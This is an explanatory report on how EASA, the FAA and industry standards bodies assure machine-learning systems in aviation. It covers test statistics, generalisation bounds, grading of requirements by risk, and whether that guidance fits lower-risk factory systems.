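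EASA allows a company to use a trained model that it has bought or downloaded. The company must first assess whether the model suits the new task and conditions (RU-01) and deactivate functions it does not need (RU-03). It still has to prepare its own test set. It can rely on the supplier's documentation for much of the training work, but if that is inadequate, the company has to meet the objectives itself. This may be impossible if the makers of a downloaded model never published the training data.

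### Generalisation bounds

Objective LM-04 reads, "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." The generalisation gap is the difference between the error measured in development and the error in operation. Nobody can know the gap exactly, but a developer can try to show that it is smaller than some tolerance ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For the crack detector, ε might be 0.01 and δ 0.05, which means being 95% confident that the gap is less than one percentage point.

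One approach starts from the complexity of the model. The more patterns a type of model can fit, the more easily it can fit its training data by accident. A common measure of this is the VC dimension, named after the mathematicians Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of examples for which models of that type could reproduce every possible assignment of two labels. EASA gives the following bound for a VC dimension d and N training examples:

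gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

The bound gets tighter as N grows and looser as d grows, and for large networks it is too loose to be useful. With a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for an image network, and ten million training images, the formula gives a gap of up to 55 percentage points. Reducing the gap to one point would take about 124 billion images. The network may well perform much better than this, but the formula can't be used to show it. EASA acknowledges that bounds for large models are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of training data, but it does not rule out tighter ones in future.

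In the meantime it points to bounds from testing, which do not depend on the model's complexity. They need a large separate test set instead. For one fixed model and independent test samples, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples n:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating the error to within one percentage point at 95% confidence requires n = ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400 samples. Raising the confidence to 99% increases n only to about 26,500, but narrowing the margin to a tenth of a percentage point at 95% confidence increases it a hundredfold, to about 1.8 million.

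The calculation assumes one fixed model. If a team tests 100 finished models on the same samples and keeps the best, it needs about 41,500 samples for the same guarantee, because one of the 100 may look good by chance. If the team changes the model after seeing the results, even this larger figure no longer holds.

### Testing for rare failures

Often the developer only needs to show that failures are rarer than some limit p. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent samples would be (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So a developer who tests about 3/p samples and sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below p. A failure during the test raises the number of samples needed.

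| Failure rate to rule out | Samples needed with no failures | Samples needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

The developer has to fix the number of samples and permitted failures in advance. Someone who keeps adding samples until the result looks acceptable will approve too many bad models. The test can also reject good models. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 samples, a model that averages one in 3,000 is three times better than required, but it has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 samples without a failure.

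The workshop can measure how often the crack detector misses cracks only by testing it on cracked blades, and it would need 3,000 of them to rule out a miss rate of one in 1,000. If one blade in 200 is cracked, the workshop would have to inspect about 600,000 blades to find that many. It could make artificial cracks instead, but then it would have to show that they look like real ones.

A failure rate per sample also differs from a failure rate per flight hour, and converting one into the other depends on how long errors last and what else in the system could catch them. A landing camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, and the limit for "major" failures is one in 100,000 flight hours. If every wrong image caused a major failure and the errors were independent, the model could get only about one image in 3.6 billion wrong, and a test would need about 11 billion images.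 Neither assumption is realistic. Consecutive images are almost identical, so errors come in runs, and a well-designed system can ignore a single odd image.

Both calculations also assume that the test samples come from the same distribution as the data the model sees in operation. If the probes change, even a test on 300,000 old images may reveal very little about the model's performance with the new ones. Even with representative data, the result is only an average. If 1% of blades are of a rare type and the model misses half the cracks in them, this adds only half a percentage point to the overall miss rate, which could easily go unnoticed in an estimate accurate only to within one percentage point.

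### What MLEAP tested

EASA knew that several of these objectives were hard to meet and had a consortium investigate methods for meeting them. The project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million in EU funding, according to EASA. The consortium's members were Airbus Protect, a risk management subsidiary of Airbus; LNE, the French national testing laboratory; and Numalis, a software company that sells a tool for checking the robustness of neural networks.

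The consortium worked on three aviation systems. One transcribes air traffic controllers' instructions, with a target of getting no more than 10% of words wrong despite noise and different accents. Another detects lightning damage and dents in photographs of aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy. The third is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones in which a neural network replaces large tables of precalculated values. ACAS Xu is unusually easy to test because the tables give the correct answer at every point they contain.

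MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) draws on more than 80 publications and tools, and tests the most promising methods for checking whether a data set is complete and representative. No single method was enough to establish either. The paper describes all of them as "fuzzy" in the information they give, so experts still have to interpret the results. The methods worked better for tables and images than for speech, where the experiments produced nothing helpful. Completeness and representativeness also conflict, because developers often have to add extra examples of rare cases so that the model learns them, and this makes the data less representative.

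The MLEAP Consortium compared several generalisation bounds on a standard set of small pictures of clothing, then applied them to the aviation systems. For moderately sized networks, the bounds could be precise enough to give some confidence that test-set results would hold on new data, but the consortium found them inconclusive for deep networks. Some measures in the literature even gave better values to models that generalised worse.

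This is probably the most important finding for anyone who wants to follow LM-04. Visual inspection usually relies on deep networks, so its developers can't yet expect much from the theoretical bounds and must rely on large test sets instead. The consortium suggests adding simulations, an analysis of where the errors occur, and conformal prediction. In conformal prediction, the system gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and the developer uses separate data to adjust the set's size so that it contains the right answer, say, 95% of the time. This is useful, but its basic form also depends on the new data resembling the old.

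For robustness, the team examined mathematical methods that can prove properties of a model without testing every input. One method, abstract interpretation, uses ranges of values instead of a single image. For example, it might let every pixel vary by 2% and calculate the range of scores that could result. If the whole range stays above the threshold for reporting a crack, no change of that size can make the model miss the crack. But the calculated ranges are deliberately wider than the true ones, and they tend to widen further with each layer. In a large network, the final range may extend to both sides of the threshold even when no allowed change would alter the model's answer, in which case the method proves nothing.

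Most such proofs are also local, meaning they apply only to one image and its close variations. The developer would have to repeat the calculation for many images and would still have no guarantee about the ones in between. The consortium recommends combining these proofs with statistical testing. It considers field trials and expert judgement the most practical options but gives them less weight, and suggests they might be enough for low-criticality applications. Numalis has a commercial interest in the mathematical methods, though the report is fairly open about their limits.

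The project also questioned what a target such as 95% accuracy means. A developer needs to know how errors are distributed among the 5% of cases the model gets wrong, and whether the rest of the system can deal with them. An airline may not mind much if the errors all involve faint scratches, but a model with the same accuracy is useless for the job if they all involve lightning strikes near a fuel tank.

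### The industry standard

EASA's objectives leave much of the method open. For conventional software, European and North American authorities accept DO-178C. Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International, which publishes engineering standards, and EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation equipment in Europe, has been trying to write an equivalent for machine learning. SAE calls the document ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324.

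The draft standard closely resembles EASA's approach, with a similar W-shaped process and a "machine learning constituent" that developers would implement under the existing software and hardware standards. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the first issue covers only supervised learning with a frozen model, in aircraft and air traffic management, up to assurance level C or its equivalents. It leaves out information security and human factors, so a company could follow the whole standard and still have a good deal of EASA's guidance to address.

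Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worries mainly that the draft standard will arrive too late for its own rulemaking. EASA also wants the standard to remain usable for both aircraft and air traffic management and to reflect experience from real projects. The FAA objects that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for properties of the model, such as its expected error, the confidence in that figure and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then to show that the deployed system meets them.

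The difference is partly one of emphasis, because the W also includes tests of the deployed model, but it still affects where a company spends its money. Careful records of the data and training can reveal an error that no test triggered, such as a batch of wrong labels for a rare type of blade. But good records do not prove that a model works, and a company that bought its model may have no records of the training.

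The standard is well behind schedule. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened its own draft for comment on 1 August that year (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The committee then planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026, but it missed the publication date. In late October, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The target for the companion documents on use cases and reinforcement learning is June 2027. Until the authorities accept a finished standard, each applicant has to agree its methods with EASA or the FAA project by project.

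## The case for holding all AI to full aviation standards

*Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a December 2025 joint position paper by the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents European pilots, and IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, states that AI "must be regulated and certified to the same standard as any other system", especially on board aircraft, in air traffic control and in maintenance. The two groups argue that calling something AI does not justify less scrutiny. They also consider "black box" systems, whose inputs, processing and decisions nobody can understand or trace, unsuitable for these roles.

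"The same standard" might mean that AI has to be as safe as a conventional system, which EASA also wants. Or it might mean that developers have to be able to explain it as fully as conventional software, which is possible for hardly any neural network. The pilots lean towards the second meaning. EASA lets an applicant compensate for some gaps in explanation with an extra layer of protection, such as an independent monitor. The pilots' paper doesn't include this option or specify how much understanding would be enough.

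The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation*, which represents the view of US manufacturers, uses almost the same words to call for equal requirements for systems with equal risk. But the manufacturers fear that regulators will ask more of AI than of conventional systems, which is the opposite of the pilots' concern.

The pilots also want to limit what AI may do, however good the evidence that it works. They say an AI system should only present options, with its confidence in each and how it selected them, and the pilot should choose one and start any action. This would fit EASA's Level 1 but exclude most of Level 2, in which the system can act by itself under supervision. One of their reasons is liability. If a pilot and a system share a decision, it may be unclear who is liable, and people may then protect themselves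 instead of choosing the safest course. Pilots have a professional interest in keeping these decisions, but that doesn't make their argument wrong.

Commenting on NPA 2025-07 to Halldale, ECA cautioned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. This puts it at odds with EASA, whose proposal covers Level 2. Airlines were also preparing a response, and their trade association was collecting members' comments in February (IATA, 2026). EASA normally publishes comments together with its answers, which were still outstanding in September.

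EASA (2025) surveyed aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI. Their average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7, and about two-thirds rejected at least one use. A strong majority wanted robust regulation and supervision. This shows support for oversight in general, and someone who rejected one use may accept the other seven.

### Failures that tests miss

The pilots' demand fits a more general argument for comprehensive assurance. Serious failures are rare, so a developer can run a large test without seeing any, and even a huge test will miss them if it leaves out the unusual conditions that cause them. A good test score therefore needs support from other evidence, such as where the data came from and who checked the labels. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, lists five kinds of evidence in DO-178C: records of reviews, analyses and tests, links between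 requirements and code, and evidence that the developer followed the planned process. The evidence also has to support the specific claim it is cited for and pass review by someone who didn't produce it.

This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but a weaker one for any particular list of objectives, because nobody knows how many rare failures each extra record prevents.

The same statistics apply in a factory, but the consequences differ. If a fleet makes 1,000 flights a day and a fault causes a crash once in 100,000 flights, there will be a crash about every 100 days. If a tile factory inspects 20,000 tiles a day and its model misjudges one in 100,000, it will misjudge about 50 tiles in a year of 250 working days. The factory can tolerate those errors and learn from returned tiles, but an airline can't rely on crashes to find faults.

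But a single cause can produce many errors. If the factory introduces a new glaze that hides cracks from the camera, the model might pass every cracked tile until somebody notices. The loss then depends on how much the factory ships between checks. For tiles it may be a few pallets, but for a part that goes into thousands of washing machines and fails two years later, it could be an expensive recall. The argument from rare failures therefore applies to some industrial systems whose failures would only cost the company money, although a plant may be able to limit the loss more cheaply by checking samples from each batch.

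### Errors that users cannot see

Users can't do all the checking themselves, because a model's wrong answers often look like right ones. ECA and IFALPA warn that a system outside its intended conditions may stop responding or produce a made-up solution without alerting the user. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) has similar concerns. Its *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)* (2026) mentions hidden biases, unexpected behaviour and brittleness, where a model works well until conditions change slightly and then fails badly.

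IFATCA concludes that it would be unreasonable to hold a controller fully accountable for the errors of an opaque system, because the controller has no influence over how the manufacturer designs and validates it. In its view, designers, manufacturers, regulators and the organisations that run air traffic services should share the responsibility according to their actual control and knowledge. If users can't find the errors, someone with access to the data and the model has to look for them before the system goes into use.

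Much the same applies to factories. An operator on a production line probably knows even less about the model than a controller would, and many of the model's errors leave no trace. If a vision system passes a defective part, the part leaves with the good ones, whereas a part rejected by mistake can still be inspected. If a predictive maintenance model recommends replacing a bearing early, the plant throws the bearing away and never learns whether it would have lasted another year.

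Somebody other than the operator should therefore check the model. This could be a customer's quality engineer with a box of known good and bad parts, and doesn't have to be an aviation authority. The more quickly and cheaply the plant can find errors afterwards, the less this check has to cover.

### Aids that people come to depend on

People may stop checking advice that is nearly always right, so having a person make the decision may not justify less assurance for a system that only advises. The crack detector and the second inspection that backs it up together miss about 3 cracks in 100,000 if their errors are independent. If the second check is an inspector who gradually starts to look only where the model flags a crack, the combined miss rate rises to at least the model's own 3 in 1,000, a hundred times as high. The original safety assessment would then no longer describe how people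 use the model, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

ECA and IFALPA worry that pilots who depend too much on assistance will neglect their own senses. They want "calibrated" trust, which matches what the system can do, and they reject attempts to promote trust in AI as a kind of branding. IFATCA is more concerned about skills. Designers often automate routine work and leave the rare, complicated situations to people, who then get little practice for the situations in which they are needed. IFATCA proposes keeping controllers actively involved in normal work and training them for the system's failure.

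EASA accepts much of this. It told the Asian and Pacific authorities that users may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It also wants assurance effort to reflect both the risk and how heavily people rely on a system.

The mechanism is plausible, but these documents don't measure how often or how quickly it happens. Participants in EASA's survey were also concerned about losing skills, but this doesn't show that they actually lost any.

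The problem could well be worse in a factory, because a plant may have no equivalent of the recurrent training and checks that pilots go through. Yet some industrial systems avoid it. If a camera replaces the human inspector from the first day, nobody will mistake it for an aid, and the plant can assess it as the only inspection. The difficult cases are tools that a plant buys for advice and later relies on for decisions, such as a model that suggests kiln temperatures to an operator who now accepts every suggestion. A plant could deal with this by reassessing the tool when its use changes. Applying the strictest standard to every advisory tool in advance would also work but would cost much more.

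### Pressure to weaken standards

Buyers can't easily see how much work went into assurance, so a supplier can do less of it and charge a lower price. Governments may also be tempted to loosen their rules if that attracts companies. One demanding standard for everyone would remove the advantage of doing less.

The Aerospace Industries Association warns that regional differences must not lead to a "global race to the bottom" as countries compete for an advantage in AI. The manufacturers' warning supports a common standard more than a high one, because the association proposes common safety goals and recognition of other regulators' findings, not the strictest possible rules. It wants regulators to begin with lower-risk applications and add new rules only where they find genuine gaps. It would also leave questions of bias and discrimination to others, although EASA's guidance includes an ethics-based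 assessment.

The case for a common standard is particularly strong in aviation, because an aircraft approved in one country flies over many others and its passengers can't inspect the software. A tile factory, by contrast, pays for most of its vision system's mistakes itself, so it has a good reason to ask the supplier for evidence. It may still choose badly, especially if no one there understands machine learning, but it doesn't gain by accepting a worse system. This incentive fails when a system's mistakes harm someone else, such as a worker beside the machine or a driver who depends on a brake disc it inspected. Common minimum rules make more sense for such systems, which are mostly outside the lower-risk group.

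### What aviation's experience can teach

Despite the title of his paper, Zietsman argues that aviation's software standards don't work for AI systems, because developers can't trace a network's behaviour to its requirements and some systems can give different answers to the same input. He wants to apply aviation's principles instead to the documents that govern AI, such as company policies and system prompts, which are standing instructions that tell a language model how to behave. Such a document stays the same until someone edits it, so a reviewer can check whether it is complete even if the AI's behaviour varies.

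Zietsman takes three principles from certification: the document should link each claim to a way of checking it, define what counts as enough evidence, and state when it stops being valid. The last principle comes from DO-330, aviation's standard for approving the software tools that developers use. If a company uses an approved tool in a new environment, it has to show that the new environment is equivalent to the old one. If the tool itself changes, the company has to analyse the effects and renew the affected parts of the approval.

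Zietsman had five AI models score 34 governance documents on seven principles, worth one point each, to find out how far current practice falls short. None stated when it would expire, and 32 scored below 3.5. Zietsman designed the scale himself and acknowledges that low scores don't show that it measures anything important. Nobody has yet compared the scores with actual failures.

The paper credits its three principles with making aviation software among the most reliable in any safety-critical field. The principles may well have helped, but aviation also has backup systems, trained crews and thorough accident investigations, and the paper doesn't separate the principles' effects from those of these other safeguards.

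Random variation matters less for the systems in most factories. A language model may choose its words partly at random, whereas a frozen vision model normally gives the same answer to the same image. The Aerospace Industries Association argues that existing certification is largely suitable for such fixed models. That seems too optimistic, since a fixed model can make the same mistake every time, and a reviewer could not trace that mistake to a line of code.

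Zietsman's point about expiry is probably the most useful for industry. His example is ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for drones. Developers can prove that its network matches the tables it replaces, but the tables assume perfect sensors and certain limits on how aircraft manoeuvre. If those assumptions fail, the proof no longer shows that the system is safe. An inspection station depends on similar assumptions about its lamps, camera and product. A plant could list them on one page and retest the station whenever one changes, which would have caught the new glaze.

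### Aviation standards in a factory

None of these groups asks for aviation-grade assurance in factories, so the idea that every industrial model should meet full aviation standards is an extension of their arguments. The pilots, controllers and manufacturers all write about aviation. Zietsman also looks at other sectors, but he wants the requirements to increase with risk. His provisional minimum is 6 points out of 7 for high-risk uses and 3.5 for minimal-risk ones.

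Holding all AI to full aviation standards would also be difficult, because much of the standard for machine learning is unfinished. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA sets objectives for concepts such as the operational design domain, but that regulators have no guidelines yet on the tools and methods for meeting them. A tile factory would have to invent its own methods without being able to discuss them with EASA, as an aircraft company can.

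A simpler objection is that aviation applies different levels of rigour to different systems. A factory that treated its tile sorter exactly as aviation treats conventional software would put it at level E and have no objectives to meet.

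## The case that aviation guidance already adjusts to risk

Aviation grades a system by its use, so the same model can face very different demands. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network that reads airport signs from a camera on the aircraft. If it only shows the signs to a pilot who is still looking out of the window, a mistake has minor effects and the system gets assurance level D. A version that warns the crew or brakes automatically when the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission gets level C. A version that supports fully autonomous taxiing gets level B or A, depending on the category of aircraft.

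EASA answers the charge that its AI guidance is too heavy by saying that it grades requirements by risk. The agency told Halldale that its framework lets low-risk applications "advance more rapidly" and keeps the stronger safety and oversight measures for the most critical ones. Chapter D of the 2024 Concept Paper covers this grading and includes a table that applies it to every objective.

### How the objectives scale

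The table's two criteria are the AI level of the system and the assurance level of the item that contains the model. For each assurance level, EASA specifies whether the applicant should satisfy an objective with independence, should satisfy it, or may decide whether to satisfy it. "With independence" generally means that someone other than the person who did the work checks it.

EASA took this idea from conventional software. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) reproduces some of the grades in DO-178C, the airborne software standard. For example, developers must verify that their algorithms are accurate at levels A, B and C, and the check must be independent at levels A and B. Level D doesn't require the check.

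The AI level rises with a system's authority, and each higher level adds objectives without removing any. Some objectives apply from Level 1A upwards, others start at 1B or 2A, and the rest apply only at 2B. The two criteria are largely independent, so a safety-critical Level 1A tool has few objectives but a strict grade for each.

The table lists 130 objectives, of which 21 are for trustworthiness analysis, 63 for AI assurance, 44 for human factors and 2 for safety risk mitigation. Few systems could need all of them, whatever their risk. Fourteen concern spoken language or gestures, three concern trained models that the applicant reuses, two concern surrogate models, which imitate a slower or larger calculation, and one applies only to unsupervised learning. The crack detector for engine blades has none of these features, so 110 objectives remain before its AI level or assurance level is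 considered.

For conventional software, DO-178C drops the most objectives between levels C and D. Moving from level A to level C removes 9 of its 71 objectives, and moving from C to D removes 36 more. Testing is also less demanding at lower levels. According to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025), developers at level B have to show that their tests exercise every decision in the code, while those at level C have to show only that their tests exercise every statement.

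Some of the hardest AI objectives in EASA's table also do not apply at the lowest assurance levels. EXP-05, on monitoring whether inputs are still within the tested range, applies only at the stricter levels. The same is probably true of LM-04, on generalisation bounds. EASA restricts unsupervised learning to level D partly because methods for meeting LM-04 are immature, and that restriction would make little sense if LM-04 applied at level D. If so, the maker of a level D inspection aid could skip the theoretical bounds that the MLEAP Consortium found inconclusive for deep networks.

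The table is proportionate in that it adjusts to how critical the function is, but it does not consider what each objective costs to meet. For example, the applicant may leave out input monitoring at the lowest level, even though a program that detects when a camera's images have become darker than usual might take an engineer a day to write and could catch one of the most common causes of trouble. A developer who wanted the most protection for a small budget would choose a somewhat different list of objectives.

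The legal changes EASA expects also depend on the AI level. For aircraft design, EASA expects no change to the certification rules for Levels 1A, 1B and 2A, while Level 2B would need new guidance. In maintenance, the existing rules suit Level 1 because a person still signs for each finished task and releases the aircraft to service. Level 2 needs more attention because a person has to sign for work that a system did. Level 3 would require major changes because a system that found a problem would in effect withdraw the aircraft from service, and nobody would sign that the aircraft was fit to fly. In pilot training, EASA advises starting with ground lessons and simulator tasks.

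### The part that is always required

Trustworthiness analysis is the exception to this grading. EASA writes that it is "always required and should be performed in its full spectrum" for any application.

About a sixth of the list is therefore fixed. For example, the maker of the tool that suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot can accept or change, still has to analyse the system's environmental effects from development to disposal (ET-06), comply with data protection law (ET-03) and assess whether pilots will lose a skill (ET-08), in addition to the safety and security work. Most of the answers would be short, and for some topics a sentence explaining why the question doesn't apply would probably be enough. So the 21 objectives need not all involve substantial work. But someone has to understand the questions well enough to answer them, and the authority has to read the answers.

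EASA points out that safety and security assessments are already mandatory in aviation, and that its guidance adds only what is specific to AI. An aircraft company already has the staff and templates for these assessments, and usually a previous one to start from, though the ethics-based assessment is newer to it.

The trustworthiness analysis block has also grown, from 14 objectives in the first issue of EASA's Concept Paper, in 2021, to 21 in the second. Ethics objectives rose from two to eight, although some of the additions may only spell out questions already in the ethics checklist. In 2021, EASA expected later work on Levels 2 and 3 to add objectives and so "virtually reduce the footprints" of Level 1 systems. Those additions would lower Level 1's share of the objectives without reducing the work for the maker of a simple system.

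The guidance is slightly flexible on security. Some fields of aviation grade security separately, on a scale of three security assurance levels. In those fields, EASA allows further adjustment of the objectives on protective measures (IS-02) and on testing them (IS-03), and the table lets applicants negotiate some objectives with the authority. Fields without such a scale don't have this option.

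### The limit at the top

EASA limits how critical a machine-learning component may be, and the limit is a little stricter for air traffic software than for airborne systems, as the following table shows. Each row corresponds to a column of EASA's table, which places the scales side by side. SWAL and AL are two scales for air traffic software.

| Airborne level | Air traffic, SWAL scale | Air traffic, AL scale | Supervised learning | Unsupervised learning |
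|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| B | – | 2 | Not accepted | Not accepted |
| C | 2 | 3 | Accepted for airborne systems only | Not accepted |
| – | 3 | 4 | Accepted | Not accepted |
| D | 4 | 5 | Accepted | Accepted |

EASA would therefore consider the runway sign reader as a display or a warning system, but not yet as the vision system of an aircraft that taxis by itself. It would also not yet consider an air traffic system in the same row as the warning system.

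Nobody can currently get a machine-learning component approved at level A or B, so those columns of EASA's table mostly indicate what it may ask for in future. This weakens the common complaint, which the full table might seem to support, that EASA imposes its strictest demands on every user of machine learning. For now, the guidance is aimed at the less critical systems in aviation, and these are the systems for which EASA had to decide how much work was reasonable.

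The limit has become firmer over time. In 2021, EASA said only that it anticipated a limitation for components at the highest levels. By 2024, it said it would initially accept nothing above the limit, but promised to revisit this once it had more experience. EASA's draft rules of November 2025, which respond to the AI Act, also start with a cap on criticality.

However, a failure in a less critical system, such as one at level C, can still injure someone, and EASA's table has no column for level E, the level for systems with no effect on safety.

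### Level D under the older standards

Some engineers argued that the least critical systems needed no new guidance. In their 2022 paper, Dmitriev and colleagues checked whether the developer of a level D neural network could use ordinary methods to meet each objective in the existing standards for airborne software, electronic hardware and whole systems. They hoped that companies could then start using such systems immediately.

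Dmitriev and colleagues' argument depends on treating a trained network as low-level requirements. In DO-178C, high-level requirements describe what the software should do, and low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from. They propose training the network before software development begins and then giving it to the programmers as a finished design. The network serves as the low-level requirements because a programmer can turn its multiplications and additions directly into code. The high-level requirements remain ordinary text, for example that the system must recognise signs at certain distances. The approach comes from DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C for developers who design software as executable models.

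The main obstacle for neural networks is that nobody can trace their parameters to particular functions. At level D, developers don't have to, because DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at that level. They also don't have to measure code coverage, which would reveal little about a network. They still have to test the software against the high-level requirements, in normal and abnormal conditions, and check that it works on the intended computer. They also need plans, version control and quality assurance, which work much the same way for a network as for other software.

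The result depends on how the developer classifies the network's parameters. DO-178C also has rules for files that change how a program behaves without changing its code, such as configuration tables. If the developer treated the parameters as such a file, an objective that applies even at level D would require the developer to verify all the behaviour that results from them. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for a large network, so they treat the parameters as part of the design instead. This choice has a precedent in the rules for executable models, but an authority would have to agree with it.

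The analysis covers only networks that developers train in advance and then freeze. It also examines paperwork, all of which a developer could complete with a mediocre network. DO-178C was written for programmed software, so its level D objectives don't require developers to check whether the training images are representative or the labels are right. Tests against the high-level requirements might reveal such problems, but only if the requirements mention the conditions in which the network fails. Even then, tests of a requirement to recognise signs "in rain" could miss failures in heavy rain if all the test images show drizzle.

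EASA's 2024 guidance, by contrast, sets level D objectives on data and training that DO-178C lacks, in addition to the trustworthiness analysis. This is better suited to how trained models fail, but if EASA applies the guidance to a project, even the least critical airborne network needs considerably more work than DO-178C's 26 objectives for level D. The guidance does adjust to risk, though its minimum requirements are higher than those for conventional software.

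For the runway sign reader at level C, Dmitriev and colleagues tried a different way to reduce the burden. They ran two networks side by side, with different designs, written in different programming languages by different people. Each network was trained on images from a different flight simulator. A monitor passes on the first network's answer only if both networks identify the same sign in roughly the same part of the image. Otherwise, it marks the result as invalid. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that this protection allows each network to be developed to level D, although the system as a whole is level C.

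Conventional aviation design often works like this, but EASA's rule against lowering the level of items inside a machine-learning component, already in its 2021 guidance, appears to exclude it. The experiment gives some reason for such caution. Dmitriev and colleagues chose the monitor's threshold so that the system would be available more than 95% of the time. At that threshold, the two networks count as agreeing on a sign's position when their boxes overlap by only about a third of their combined area. This keeps the display working, but it isn't an estimate of how often both networks will make the same mistake. Both networks may fail on a sign half covered in snow, even if they are written in different programming languages.

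### Tools whose output someone checks

In its September 2026 paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA called proportionality "a cornerstone of the framework". It said authorities should introduce AI with evidence proportionate to its effect on safety and operations, and suggested ways to prepare "without creating unnecessary burden". The paper is a policy statement, so an applicant can't use it to demand an exemption, but one of its ideas goes further than the 2024 table.

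Aviation sometimes requires a company to qualify a tool, which means showing that the tool is reliable enough for its purpose. For AI tools that approved organisations use in their work, as opposed to systems that become part of an aircraft, EASA proposes a risk-based filter adapted to each field of aviation. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the company should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

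Suppose an aircraft maker uses a language model to draft test procedures, and an engineer who didn't write the prompts checks every procedure against the requirements before anyone runs it. The company may not have to show how the model was trained, because the engineer would catch a bad draft. If the engineer checks only one procedure in ten, the company is relying on the model for the other nine and would need evidence that the model is good enough.

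The filter is most useful where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. A planner may need a day to draw up a maintenance schedule but only ten minutes to confirm that it breaks no rule. Inspection results are harder to check. To verify that the crack detector has missed nothing, someone would have to inspect every blade again, so the detector would save the workshop very little work. Checking only the flagged blades would catch false alarms but not missed cracks. The exemption is therefore least valuable for inspection, one of the most common uses of machine learning in both aviation and industry.

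"Independently" is also a demanding condition, because the check would have to stay independent even after people had got used to a tool that was rarely wrong.

### The FAA's step-by-step approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first published in 2024, is much less detailed than EASA's guidance and consists mainly of principles and planned work. One principle is to start with lower-risk applications and use that experience to work out what to require of riskier ones. The roadmap also separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed once in use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, because the two need different kinds of assurance.

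Another principle is what the FAA calls the safety continuum, under which the rigour it requires depends partly on the type of aircraft and operation. An older example is AC 23.1309-1E, the FAA's 2011 guidance for small aeroplanes. For a catastrophic failure condition on a light aircraft with one piston engine, it requires level C and accepts a probability of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, instead of the airliner's level A and 10⁻⁹. Such aircraft carry few people, and if equipment is very expensive, owners might not install devices that would make them safer. A continuum like this can adjust to the number of people at risk and the cost of assurance, which a single table of objectives can't do.

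The FAA also worked with Daedalean on a research report about a system that uses a camera and a neural network to guide an aircraft to land. Dmitriev and colleagues describe the report as a practical assessment of the W-shaped process.

The roadmap has no equivalent of EASA's table, so a US developer can't look up which objectives don't apply to a low-criticality system. The developer has to reach an agreement with the FAA instead. That agreement can be sensible for a simple system, but the developer may not know beforehand how much evidence will be enough. A company can at least see from EASA's long list what it might be asked for. For a small firm, a long list with known exemptions could be easier to budget for than a short set of principles.

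### Scaling inside aviation and complaints from outside

Within aviation, the guidance largely does adjust to risk. EASA varies most of its objectives with risk, applies the guidance first to less critical systems, and is considering exemptions for some tools.

The complaint from industry is harder to answer in this way, because aviation's scale measures harm to aircraft and people, not financial loss. Suppose one model could spoil a batch of tiles worth €5,000 and another could spoil a batch of medicine ingredients worth €5 million, but a laboratory would catch either bad batch before anyone used it. By aviation's definitions, neither failure has a safety effect, so both systems would be at level E, for which DO-178C has no objectives and EASA's AI guidance has no column. The owner of the second model would surely want more evidence than the owner of the first, but the scale gives no basis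 for deciding how much.

If the plant chose the nearest column instead, level D, it would take on the whole trustworthiness analysis and any other objectives that apply at that level. The requirements therefore jump from no objectives at the lowest step to at least 21 at the next, and most of the systems that industry is arguing about fall between the two. The jump is larger for a plant than for an aircraft company, which already carries out safety and security assessments for other reasons.

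A plant could still borrow EASA's principle that assurance effort should match both the risk and the reliance placed on the system. A model that drafts a production schedule for a planner to check would need little assurance of its own, while one that sends settings straight to a kiln would need more, even if both came from the same supplier. The plant would have to judge the financial risk for itself, and reconsider that judgement if the planner stopped checking the schedules.

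## The case that the guidance is too heavy for lower-risk industrial systems

Most published versions of this complaint are passing remarks. In *Industrial AI Robustness Card*, Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues (2025) call EASA's 2024 guidance "likely too comprehensive to follow for non-high-risk Industrial AI systems". They also find it "only partially relevant for industrial time series", the streams of sensor readings that machines produce.

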